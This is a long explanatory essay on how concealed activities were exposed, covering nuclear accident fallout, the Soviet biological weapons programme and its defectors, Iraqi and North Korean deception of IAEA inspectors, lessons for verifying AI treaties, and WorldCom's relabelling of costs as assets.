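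Other countries could learn a lot about the accident from its fallout. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory calculated roughly when it happened, and used measurements from Europe to work out the chemical conditions behind the reactor's two main releases.

The Chernobyl plant was never a secret, but the Soviet government tried to hide the accident and, for much longer, faults in the reactor's design. A test at a similar reactor in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods, which are supposed to slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up. In July 1986 the country's leaders discussed a report by Boris Shcherbina, who headed the government's inquiry. According to *Hidden Cold War History*, which reproduces a National Security Archive briefing, Shcherbina described shortcuts that had led to numerous smaller accidents, and wanted to stop building reactors of this type. The next month,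 Soviet delegates told a meeting in Vienna that the operators were mainly at fault. The IAEA's advisers did not put more of the blame on the design until 1992, and they could not have learned from the fallout what Soviet engineers had known before the accident.

### Can anyone rely on accidents?

Accidents quickly expose a hidden activity only when something measurable crosses a border. By Soviet figures, Chernobyl released about 25 times as much radioactivity as escaped from the Mayak site. A fire also carried Chernobyl's radioactivity high into the air for days, towards countries that already had monitors at their nuclear plants. The contamination from Mayak settled deep inside the Soviet Union. The Sverdlovsk cloud contained less than a gram of spores and passed in a day, so foreign scientists had almost no chance of measuring it.

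Evidence that crosses a border exposes an accident only if whoever notices it speaks up. The CIA had evidence of the Kyshtym disaster for years and published nothing. Sweden, by contrast, had its own population to protect after Chernobyl and no reason to keep the Soviet Union's secret.

The timing of accidents is also a matter of luck. If a secret plant had a 2% chance each year of an accident that foreigners would notice, the chance of at least one would be about 18% over ten years and 33% over twenty. The real odds are unknown, because researchers can study only the accidents that somebody eventually exposed. A careful operator would also have fewer accidents, even if it were hiding just as much.

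Even an exposed accident reveals little about quantities. The Kyshtym fallout did not show how much plutonium Mayak had made, and the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, of under a gram, could have come from a small vaccine laboratory or a weapons factory holding tonnes. Finding out which required seeing inside the site, and Russia had still not let Western inspectors in when PBS Frontline reported on the outbreak years later.

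## Why did it take defectors to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme?

The Sverdlovsk laboratory belonged to a network of 40 to 50 Soviet institutes, factories and test sites that worked on biological weapons, in breach of a treaty the Soviet Union had helped to write. Western agencies suspected this for years, but the treaty had no inspectors, and most of what outsiders could see could also be explained by vaccine production. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leadership with detailed evidence only after the head of one of the institutes defected in 1989.

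### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force since March 1975, bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons. The original British draft would also have banned research and allowed on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

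The convention sets no numerical limit either. A country may keep dangerous microbes as long as it has a peaceful or protective reason for the types and amounts it holds. Because the ban defines weapons by intent, it automatically covers new ones, but no measurement can settle a dispute. The chemical weapons treaty uses a similar definition but adds lists of chemicals and threshold quantities for inspectors to check, as the Indian defence institute IDSA (2024) points out.

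That left states' own reports. When the Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975, it said it had no biological weapons. Members later began to file declarations about their laboratories, and in its own the Soviet Union reported only defensive work.

### How Biopreparat hid the work

At the end of 1971, months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the existing Soviet biological weapons programme. Some of the pressure to expand it came from scientists who wanted money. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind the West's, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would lead to better weapons. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon, according to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological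 Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016).

In 1973 the government created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation. Many of its plants really did make medicines and veterinary products, which gave them a reason to own large fermenters. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025) gives these estimates of the programme's size:

| | Staff | Sites |
|---|---|---|
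| Biopreparat | 30,000 | Just under 40 |
| Ministry of Defence | 15,000 | About a dozen |
| Ministry of Agriculture | 10,000 | 6 |
| Whole programme | 65,000 | 40–50 |

The staff numbers for the individual sites add up to more than the total, so the figures are rough. They also rely partly on defectors. Smithson's sources for every staff number include the memoir of Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992. A review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history, also gives the figure of 65,000.

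Few of these people officially knew what they were working on. Each institute had layers of cover stories. It told ordinary staff that it did civilian research, which was true of about 15% of the work, and told those with more access that it was developing defences against germ warfare. Only staff with a special clearance learned that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance, according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation.

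Many others guessed the programme's purpose. Smithson, who interviewed more than 100 of its scientists, describes recruits puzzled by the heavy security and by orders not to talk to colleagues in neighbouring laboratories. But the KGB watched the scientists constantly, and only a handful of the most trusted could travel abroad. Unlike an engineer at Volkswagen, who could have telephoned a regulator, a Soviet scientist had no independent newspaper, court or parliament to go to.

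### Why the outside evidence was weak

A biological weapons factory looks much like any other factory that grows microbes. The same kinds of fermenter can produce vaccines, beer or anthrax, and Smithson notes that the buildings have few distinctive features that a satellite could photograph. Even a visitor inside would struggle to tell a peaceful laboratory from a military one.

A country doesn't need large stocks either, because microbes multiply. The CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), a secret memorandum by American intelligence agencies, described how this might work. Research institutes would keep small "seed" cultures and, when the order came, ship them to civilian factories that could switch to making weapons within days or weeks. Leitenberg later counted at least seven or eight such standby plants. Together, they could have begun producing thousands of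 tons of agent within a year of an order.

The American analysts therefore had much of the design right four years before Pasechnik arrived. But they acknowledged that their data did not "incontrovertibly" link the new agents to known weapons tests, and that the Soviet Union could limit the work to what other countries might accept as defensive. They also treated it as proven that Soviet toxins, known as "yellow rain", had been used in Southeast Asia. A separate estimate released by the CIA called this a violation of the convention. According to the University of Maryland presentation, the Soviet programme never produced those fungal toxins. A minister reading the intelligence in 1985 would have had trouble telling that the accusation about new agents was sound and the one about yellow rain was not.

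Western suspicion was much older than the treaty's enforcement problems. *Enigma of Soviet BW*, an early CIA essay, describes analysts relying on speculation and analogy, and assuming that America's large programme must have prompted a Soviet one. Suspicion became public after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and in 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency issued an unclassified report, *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested to Moscow about Sverdlovsk six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were damaging the convention.

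David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who took part in all the later inspections, thought the intelligence on the programme was impressive by the mid-1980s. He writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) that it still took a defector to make the case credible enough for senior politicians to act. The intelligence agencies had not dismissed the threat, but they could not prove it, and leaders had other business with Moscow.

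### What Pasechnik disclosed

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. According to an obituary (Wright, 2001, *Vladimir Pasechnik*), he described a network of secret laboratories behind a commercial front, working on diseases such as plague and anthrax. He also told British officials about Biopreparat's efforts to engineer new pathogens. Unlike the satellite images, his account explained what people were doing inside particular buildings and why.

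Britain shared the defector's information with the United States, and both governments kept it quiet. His name first appeared in the British press in January 1993, in The Spectator (1993).

Soviet officials knew that Pasechnik could expose them. The journalist David Hoffman obtained Kremlin papers from the period, which he describes in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict every earlier denial, and the Foreign Ministry backed down.

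On 14 May the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a selective account of the programme. On 17 May the American secretary of state, James Baker, gave the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on the programme. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true but would check. On 1 August he told Baker that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons, using talking points that officials had drafted in Zaikov's office.

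Leitenberg counts as many as 15 such approaches between May 1990 and July 1991. The two Western governments kept up the pressure in private because neither wanted to weaken Gorbachev while he was losing his hold on power. Leitenberg concluded from the Politburo papers that Gorbachev knew about the programme while denying it.

### What the inspectors met in January 1991

Gorbachev agreed to let a joint British and American team visit four Biopreparat institutes, but the two sides spent months negotiating the terms, which gave the institutes time to clean up and rehearse their explanations.

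At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some test chambers, claiming these were under quarantine. At Vector, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said chambers for testing explosive dispersal were for agricultural projects and special milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors could not examine documents, and they argued with their hosts about taking samples.

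Kelly writes that the inspectors had to check these explanations against intelligence, especially what defectors had told them, because they had no honest declarations to rely on. A visitor who knew nothing about the institute in Leningrad might have accepted the story about the salt.

Soviet officials demanded to visit American sites in return. In December 1991 they toured four, including derelict bunkers and filling lines from the weapons programme that President Nixon had ended in 1969. They concluded that the United States had shut the programme down but kept the ability to restart it.

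Alibek took part in the visits in both countries. After he defected in autumn 1992, he confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived the inspectors. He also knew more than Pasechnik about Biopreparat as a whole, since Pasechnik had run only one institute.

By then Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had already admitted publicly, under American pressure, that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that the work had continued until March 1992. His admission that year came 17 years after the treaty took effect and about two and a half years after Pasechnik's defection.

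### Why the three-power inspections collapsed

Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in April 1992, but another defector soon reported that suspicious work was continuing at Pasechnik's old institute. In September, Britain, the United States and Russia signed an agreement allowing visits to non-military biological sites at any time, and began to negotiate access to military ones.

That November, British and American observers attended a Russian inquiry into the Leningrad institute and ended up asking the questions themselves while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry found nothing wrong. In 1993 and 1994 the Western teams revisited Obolensk and inspected three other sites, where they found signs of past weapons work, such as large production lines in hardened buildings and space for equipment to fill weapons. But Russia defined each site by its legal boundaries, so the inspectors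 could not explore suspicious buildings next door.

The agreement also gave Russia the right to inspect the other two countries. In February 1994 a Russian team visited two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer. The company feared for its trade secrets and let the inspectors in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a verification protocol that governments had spent six years negotiating.

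The dispute over military laboratories ended the process. Russian negotiators wanted detailed rules and definitions before any visits. They also wanted access to American medical laboratories overseas. Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the officials who ran the programme but never did, and they had little reason to open their own institutes. Leitenberg blames Russia for the collapse. Kelly mostly agrees but also describes a loss of interest on all sides. Russia's foreign minister sent the last letter in April 1996, and the Americans never answered it.

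### How reliable were the defectors?

Pasechnik and Alibek both came from Biopreparat, which Kelly places at the edge of a programme whose centre was military. Zilinskas writes that even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions. Pasechnik, for example, had never read the memorandum in which Ovchinnikov proposed the expansion, and described it from what friends at the Academy of Sciences had told him.

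A more serious problem with Alibek's testimony is his later claim that the Soviet Union had worked on loading biological agents onto SS-18 missiles, which could reach the United States. According to the University of Maryland presentation, he had not mentioned this in his debriefings, and American intelligence does not believe that such a weapon existed. Leitenberg found no evidence for it either. He did find evidence of weapons delivered by aircraft, but these could not have reached the American mainland, apart from Alaska, so their likely targets were Europe and China.

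Some of the most frightening claims about the programme's research are hard to check. Former staff described hybrids of smallpox and other viruses, but Vector's director acknowledged only experiments with vaccinia, a related and much milder virus.

The central claim, that the Soviet Union ran a large offensive programme, has much better support. The inspectors found equipment that matched Pasechnik's descriptions, and Alibek, who had been on the Soviet side of the inspections, confirmed the deception. Zaikov wrote to Gorbachev that the military had 12 biological agents and the means to use them by 1985. His memorandum was misleading in places, but he had no obvious reason to invent that for his own leader. Western governments had much less corroboration for some of the defectors who later misled them about Iraq.

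### Russia's compliance and the talks on verification

The American government accused Russia of still running an offensive programme in 2005 (Arms Control Today, 2005) and again in 2021. The biological section of the U.S. State Department's annual compliance report (2025) again has a separate entry on Russia, as it does for China, North Korea and Iran. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have retracted Yeltsin's admission and said that even the Soviet programme was purely defensive. Outsiders cannot easily test either position. The three main military laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014 (Leitenberg, 2014).

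Experts disagree about whether inspections could settle such a case. Smithson argues that they can work, because UN inspectors in the 1990s uncovered a biological weapons programme among Iraq's civilian facilities and forced the government to admit it. But those inspectors had exceptional powers after Iraq lost a war, and Kelly thought Russia was unlikely to accept anything similar. He doubted that any procedure devised by 2002 could establish whether Russia had given up its weapons.

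The convention's members have spent the past four years discussing how to strengthen it. Their working group met again in Geneva on 7 December 2026 to seek agreement on recommendations for a 2027 review conference. The proposals include a body to assess scientific advances, but members were still discussing how to proceed on compliance and verification, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

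## How did Iraq and North Korea mislead nuclear inspectors?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, bars almost all its members from making nuclear weapons. Unlike the treaty against biological weapons, it has inspectors, and it requires those members to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Iraq still worked for nine years on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly at a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited twice a year. North Korea told the agency in May 1992 how much plutonium it had separated, and by July inspectors had found signs that its account was false. They detected North Korea's deception faster in large part because it had shown them material they could test, while Iraq had left its programme out of its declarations.

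### What inspectors checked before 1991

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and weapon designers generally want about 90%. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and technicians have to dissolve the used fuel to extract it, a step called reprocessing.

Under the IAEA's standard agreements, each state declared its nuclear material and where it kept it. Inspectors then checked the material against the records. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 20 kg and ships out 15 kg. Its books should show 105 kg. If inspectors measure 104.6 kg, they have to decide whether the 0.4 kg difference comes from measurement error or theft.

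Random sampling can work well for declared material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. If a state had tampered with 10 containers out of 100, inspectors who opened 20 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 10. But these checks did not cover undeclared sites.

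Experts have offered several reasons why negotiators left this gap, though Baker points out that most of these have little evidence behind them. The negotiators may have expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them, or thought that few countries could build one. They may also have believed that governments would never accept inspectors who could go anywhere.

The IAEA could request special inspections. Davis and Kay, who were both inspectors in Iraq in 1991, write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the agency had never done so. They found no record of any NPT member asking for one in Iraq.

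### How Iraq enriched uranium in secret

Iraq's main nuclear research centre was at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The IAEA inspected two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store there. Thorne, who led one of the post-war inspections, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, Iraqi physicists had been working on uranium enrichment since 1982, the year after Israel bombed a reactor there.

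Iraq tried several methods of enriching uranium but relied most on electromagnetic separation. Its machines, called calutrons, fired a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. Uranium-235 is slightly lighter than the more common uranium-238, so its path bends more sharply. If the beam turns through a half circle with a radius of one metre, the two isotopes land about 13 mm apart, and the operators can collect them separately.

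The United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for its first atomic bombs, then switched to a better process, so most specialists thought the method was obsolete. But Iraq had plenty of cheap hydroelectric power and did not need to enrich uranium economically. Its engineers started from published American data and made the machines more reliable by adding computer controls and fibre optics.

Using an unfashionable method also made Iraq's program easier to hide. Governments restricted exports of parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that most modern enrichment plants use, but any research laboratory could buy what a calutron needed. The largest parts were the iron cores of the magnets. Iraq's state electricity company ordered them from a European foundry as rough castings, and Iraqi factories machined them into shape. A finished magnet was about 5.5 metres across and weighed more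 than 50 tons.

Davis and Kay say the IAEA, independent experts and national agencies made a major intelligence error by not considering that Iraq might use calutrons. They leave open whether someone should have noticed how many ordinary parts Iraq was buying. The quantities look suspicious in hindsight, but an analyst would have needed to suspect calutrons already to think of adding them up.

Iraq built its first full-sized plant at Tarmiya, 45 km north of Baghdad, and a copy at Ash Sharqat. Tarmiya had no visible air defences or rings of fences, because the army had closed off the surrounding area. At design capacity, its 70 main separators could have made 15–30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. When war began in January 1991, only eight were running. One of them worked 15–25% of the time, against a target of 55%. Iraq said the plant had produced about 600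 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of only 4%.

Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb. To meet that schedule, Iraq would have had to make the machines much more reliable and install many more of them, and the inspectors were not sure it could.

Iraq also cheated on a small scale at the reactors inspectors did visit. Its scientists secretly made about three grams of plutonium using a fuel assembly intended only for display, and extracted about three more from fuel the IAEA had exempted from safeguards. The agency's planning figure for one weapon is 8 kg, so this did not bring Iraq much closer to a bomb, but it shows that cheating at declared sites could also escape the checks.

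### What exposed the programme

The evidence came out only because Iraq lost a war. After an American-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear-weapons material and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. In its first declaration, on 18 April 1991, Iraq said it had none.

The first inspection team arrived in May and found Tuwaitha in ruins. Some of the damage did not look like the result of bombing. Somebody had stripped the equipment from the buildings, wrecked a few of them further after the bombing, and scattered debris from elsewhere. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the team found an electricity supply far larger than such a factory would need. The inspectors left with strong suspicions but no proof.

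While the team was in Iraq, an electrical engineer fled the country and said he had worked on a huge electromagnetic separation project. Americans who had worked on the wartime calutrons then studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya. The defector helped mainly by explaining evidence that inspectors already had, and without the photographs, Iraq could have dismissed him as a liar.

According to a widely repeated story, American laboratories had by then found particles of enriched uranium on the clothes of freed hostages Iraq had held at Tuwaitha before the war. Neither Thorne nor Davis and Kay mention the story, so it deserves much less weight.

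Soon after the first team left, reconnaissance images showed Iraqis digging up large discs that they had buried near Tuwaitha. A second team tracked the discs to a military camp on 23 June, but guards kept it out for three days, and by then the camp was empty. On 28 June the inspectors arrived unannounced at another compound, near Fallujah. Guards again refused to let them search, but allowed some of them to climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men fired shots. Many of the loads were not fully covered, and the discs turned out to be calutron magnets.

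The photographs were excellent evidence that Iraq had undeclared enrichment equipment and had tried to hide it, but they did not show what Iraq wanted the uranium for. The Los Angeles Times (1992) therefore slightly overstated the case when it called the discs the first solid proof that Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme.

Under growing pressure, Iraq declared its enrichment work on 7 July, along with nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Under the definitions used here, this declaration counts as confirmation, and it came nine years after the work began. Iraq still denied that it had tried to design a bomb.

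Documents disproved that denial. On 23 and 24 September, inspectors searched two buildings in central Baghdad and found payrolls, purchasing records and calculations for an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear core. Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days to get the papers back. The next month, Iraq acknowledged weapons research. These papers are the best evidence of the programme's purpose, because Iraqi officials wrote them for one another and had no reason to invent a bomb project.

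Inspectors also wiped surfaces with cloths and sent these "swipes" to laboratories. According to the United Nations report on the October inspection, samples from four places in and around Tuwaitha regularly contained uranium enriched to 93%, with a different isotopic make-up from Iraq's French reactor fuel. Swipes can show that such uranium was once present, but not how much there was or who made it. Iraq admitted to enriching less than a gram of uranium beyond 10%.

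The inspectors still had not found everything when Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Afterwards Iraq gave the IAEA more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents and 17 tonnes of maraging steel, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Maraging steel is very strong and suits centrifuge rotors. Davis and Kay had noticed in 1992 that the centrifuges Iraq surrendered looked too crude for the materials it had imported. Iraq also admitted that after invading Kuwait it had started a rushed project to make one bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel.

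Kamel's defection shows how much a government can hide from inspectors who have almost unlimited legal rights. But by 1995 Iraq was hiding mainly records and materials. The inspectors had already found and destroyed the large plants, which were much harder to move.

### What North Korea declared

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It then told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium at its Yongbyon nuclear complex only once, in spring 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from a small reactor.

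Published accounts differ on how much plutonium North Korea declared it had separated. In *North Korean Plutonium Production*, Albright (1994) gives about 90 grams, recovered from rods containing about 130 grams. In *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*, Lewis gives 62 grams, recovered from 86 broken rods containing about 90 grams. Both recovered amounts are around 1% of what the IAEA thinks a bomb requires.

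Inspectors could test the date, source and quantity given in the declaration. Baker argues that reporting rules are useful even when states lie, because the rules force those states to tell more detailed lies. Syria, for example, said it had bought the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but according to the shipping documents, the barite was for filtering acid.

### How to date plutonium

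Plutonium from a reactor contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into another element, americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so freshly purified plutonium has almost none. The americium then builds up at a known rate, so inspectors can use the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 to calculate when the plutonium was purified.

About 4.85% of the remaining plutonium-241 decays each year, which corresponds to a half-life of about 14.3 years. If a sample starts with N atoms of plutonium-241, then after t years:

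plutonium-241 left = N × e^(−0.0485t)

americium-241 formed = N × (1 − e^(−0.0485t))

Dividing the second by the first gives a ratio of e^(0.0485t) − 1. The original amount N cancels out, so rearranging gives the age directly:

age in years = ln(1 + ratio) ÷ 0.0485

A ratio of 0.05 therefore means about one year. (This ignores the decay of the americium itself, which is slow enough not to matter over a few years.) A laboratory measuring samples in mid-1992 would expect roughly these ratios:

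| Plutonium purified in | Age in mid-1992 | Ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1989 | 3 years | 0.157 |
| Mid-1990 | 2 years | 0.102 |
| Mid-1991 | 1 year | 0.050 |

The IAEA took swipe samples inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where North Korean technicians handled purified plutonium. According to Albright, the results pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991, rather than a single one in 1990. Sloppy purification would leave some americium behind, making the plutonium look older than it was. That might explain the 1989 date but not the 1991 date, because leftover americium can't make plutonium look newer.

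Other isotopes also contradicted the declaration. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the higher the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel should therefore have the same share, but the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) concludes that North Korea's were inconsistent with each other and with a single reprocessing campaign.

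North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought mixing like this might explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the measurements from the glove boxes.

### Grams or kilograms?

The samples showed when technicians had purified plutonium but not how much, because the ratio would be the same for a gram as for a kilogram. The IAEA said so openly. To estimate the quantity, analysts had to combine the samples with intelligence about the reactor, which American officials said had shut down for about 70 days in 1989. Albright reasoned as follows:

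1. The isotopes in the samples implied that each tonne of fuel contained 0.27–0.30 kg of plutonium.
2. The reactor held about 50 tonnes of fuel. Judging by similar British reactors, 70 days was long enough to remove at least half of it.
3. Between 25 and 50 tonnes of fuel would therefore have contained about 7–14 kg of plutonium, enough for one or two bombs.

The first step is based on measurements, but the second shows only what the operators could have done during the shutdown and accounts for most of the uncertainty.

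Samples of reprocessing waste might have settled the matter. Satellite photographs showed two probable waste stores at Yongbyon, both disguised. One had been covered with earth and landscaped, and soil had been piled around the lower floor of the other so that it looked like a one-storey building. North Korea said both were military sites and refused to let inspectors take samples there. In February 1993 the IAEA's board demanded a special inspection. Two weeks later North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement.

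The board based that finding on the refusal of access, so the finding did not confirm any particular quantity. In 1994 the operators emptied the reactor before inspectors could select rods from known positions in the core. Those rods could have shown whether the fuel had been there since 1986, as North Korea claimed, or had replaced an earlier load.

In 2008 North Korea handed over thousands of pages of reactor records. Albright, whose estimate had allowed for as much as 14 kg of plutonium, said the records fitted North Korea's account and would have been extremely difficult to forge. The evidence that North Korea lied about the number of reprocessing campaigns is strong, but nobody outside the country knows how much plutonium it was hiding, and it may have been only grams.

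### How the IAEA changed its rules

The discoveries in Iraq embarrassed the IAEA into looking for undeclared sites. It first found that its existing agreements allowed it to do more, such as take environmental samples and ask for the designs of new plants earlier. It also began to accept tips from intelligence agencies, which its directors had previously refused to work with.

Environmental sampling became one of the main new tools for inspectors. Enrichment and reprocessing plants shed tiny particles that are hard to clean up completely. According to the IAEA, laboratories can measure the isotopes in a particle about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and so tell reactor-grade uranium from bomb-grade. In *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a report for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment considered the technique useful for finding undeclared work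 at sites under safeguards. It was less sure about undeclared sites, because inspectors have to know roughly where to take samples.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere else in the country. If a state says it cannot provide access to a place, it must try to satisfy the inspectors by other means, such as access to an adjacent site.

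The protocol is voluntary. By 2021, 132 states had it in force alongside a standard agreement, and for 60 of them the IAEA was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities. Even under the protocol, the agency depends heavily on national intelligence agencies to tell it where to look.

### How well has nuclear verification worked?

Baker finds a sharp difference between the older safeguards and later systems. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities under the older standard agreements, and the IAEA's routine checks missed them. No country is known to have built a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while the Additional Protocol was in force there. The nearest case is Iran, where inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites. Other states had told the inspectors about at least some of these sites.

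Baker finds no known major failure in the later arms treaties between Washington and Moscow that combined detailed declarations, inspections and satellites. The only accusation of a serious secret violation by either side came in 2014, when the United States said Russia had tested a type of missile banned by a 1987 treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring had worked well enough in that case.

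This record is encouraging but limited. Neither side is widely thought to have tried the worst kind of cheating, keeping far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed, so nobody knows whether inspectors would have caught it. The Additional Protocol has also had few real tests. Programmes that stayed secret would not appear in the record at all, though Baker thinks there are probably few, since countries usually want rivals to know about their nuclear weapons and new governments often reveal what old ones hid.

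Baker wrote the review to draw lessons for AI treaties, and is cautiously optimistic that rules on very large training runs can be verified, provided engineers first find secure and affordable ways to check chips. Baker also recommends starting with a limited scheme that governments can strengthen later, because every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one.

### Why governments were wrong about Iraq in 2003

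Western governments underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991 and overestimated them a decade later. UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. In the meantime, American and British officials concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, search teams found no active programmes.

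Unreliable defectors contributed to this error. The best known, an Iraqi engineer in Germany whom the Americans code-named Curveball, described mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. German intelligence questioned him and passed on reports, so American analysts could not properly test his account. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, still presented it to the Security Council in February 2003. Curveball later admitted he had made it up.

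The nuclear part of the case relied more on documents and purchases. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes that the CIA believed were for centrifuges, but they suited ordinary rockets. In March 2003, before the invasion, the IAEA told the Security Council that papers about a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were forged, and that its inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors were right, but governments that remembered 1991 had reason to doubt them.

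Iraq's conduct made the mistake easier to make. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to keep the ability to restart his programmes while appearing to cooperate so that the UN would lift its sanctions. Iraq had also lied so often that officials could treat a search that found nothing as evidence of good hiding, and no inspection can change the minds of officials who reason that way.

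Lewis fears that the United States may have made the same mistake about North Korea. American intelligence agencies judged in the 1990s that North Korea had enough plutonium for one or possibly two bombs, although the State Department's own analysts disagreed. A 1994 agreement froze the reactor at Yongbyon and kept the used fuel under IAEA watch, but it collapsed in 2002. The next year North Korea reprocessed the fuel, which held an estimated 20–28 kg of plutonium. If its 1992 declaration was roughly accurate about how much plutonium it had, North Korea went from having too little for one bomb to enough for several. Lewis thinks leaders should choose policies that still work if the intelligence is wrong. The 1994 freeze did so for plutonium, because it stopped North Korea from separating more, whether it had already hidden several kilograms or none.

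## How did WorldCom hide costs by relabelling them?

The telephone company WorldCom recorded the money it had spent but put some of it under the wrong heading, whereas Iraq left its enrichment machines out of its declarations. Between April 2001 and April 2002, WorldCom recorded about $3.5 billion of running costs as assets, which made losses look like profits. The outside auditor missed these entries for a year, but the company's internal auditors exposed them in less than three weeks once they began asking about them.

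The most detailed account is *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), by three directors who joined WorldCom's board after the scandal broke. They drew on millions of pages of documents and interviews with many employees. They could not question the executives at the centre of the fraud or anyone from the outside auditor, so the report is stronger on what happened than on who intended it.

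### Expenses and assets

When a WorldCom customer in Chicago called Paris, the call might start on a local company's line, cross WorldCom's network and finish on a French company's line. WorldCom had to pay both of those companies. It called these fees line costs, and they made up about half of its expenses.

A company must deduct an expense, such as a line cost, from its profit straight away, because the company has nothing of lasting value once the call is over. An asset, such as a new cable, will be useful for years, so the company deducts its cost gradually over that time, which is called depreciation.

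Suppose a company has revenue of 100, line costs of 50 and no other costs. It moves 8 of the line costs to an asset account and writes them off over ten years:

| | Honest accounts | After moving 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Reported line costs | 50 | 42 |
| Depreciation | 0 | 0.8 |
| Profit | 50 | 57.2 |
| Line costs as a share of revenue | 50% | 42% |
| Cash left over | 50 | 50 |

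Profit rises by 7.2, although the company has as much cash as before. The same 7.2 will come off its profits over the next nine years. If the company moves another 8 every year, depreciation builds up and the boost to profit shrinks to 6.4 in the second year and zero in the tenth. To keep its profit inflated by the same amount, the company has to move more each year.

### How WorldCom worked back from 42%

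In the late 1990s WorldCom signed long leases on other companies' networks, expecting traffic to grow quickly. It had to pay whether or not it used the lines, and the expected growth did not happen. By early 2001 line costs were about 50% of revenue, but the company had been telling investors they were around 42%. Its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, also had a personal reason to worry about the share price because he had borrowed heavily against his WorldCom shares.

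WorldCom had kept the ratio down in 1999 and 2000 by releasing about $3.3 billion of its reserves, the amounts it had set aside for bills that had not yet arrived. It had little or no justification for doing so. By the end of 2000 the reserves were nearly exhausted.

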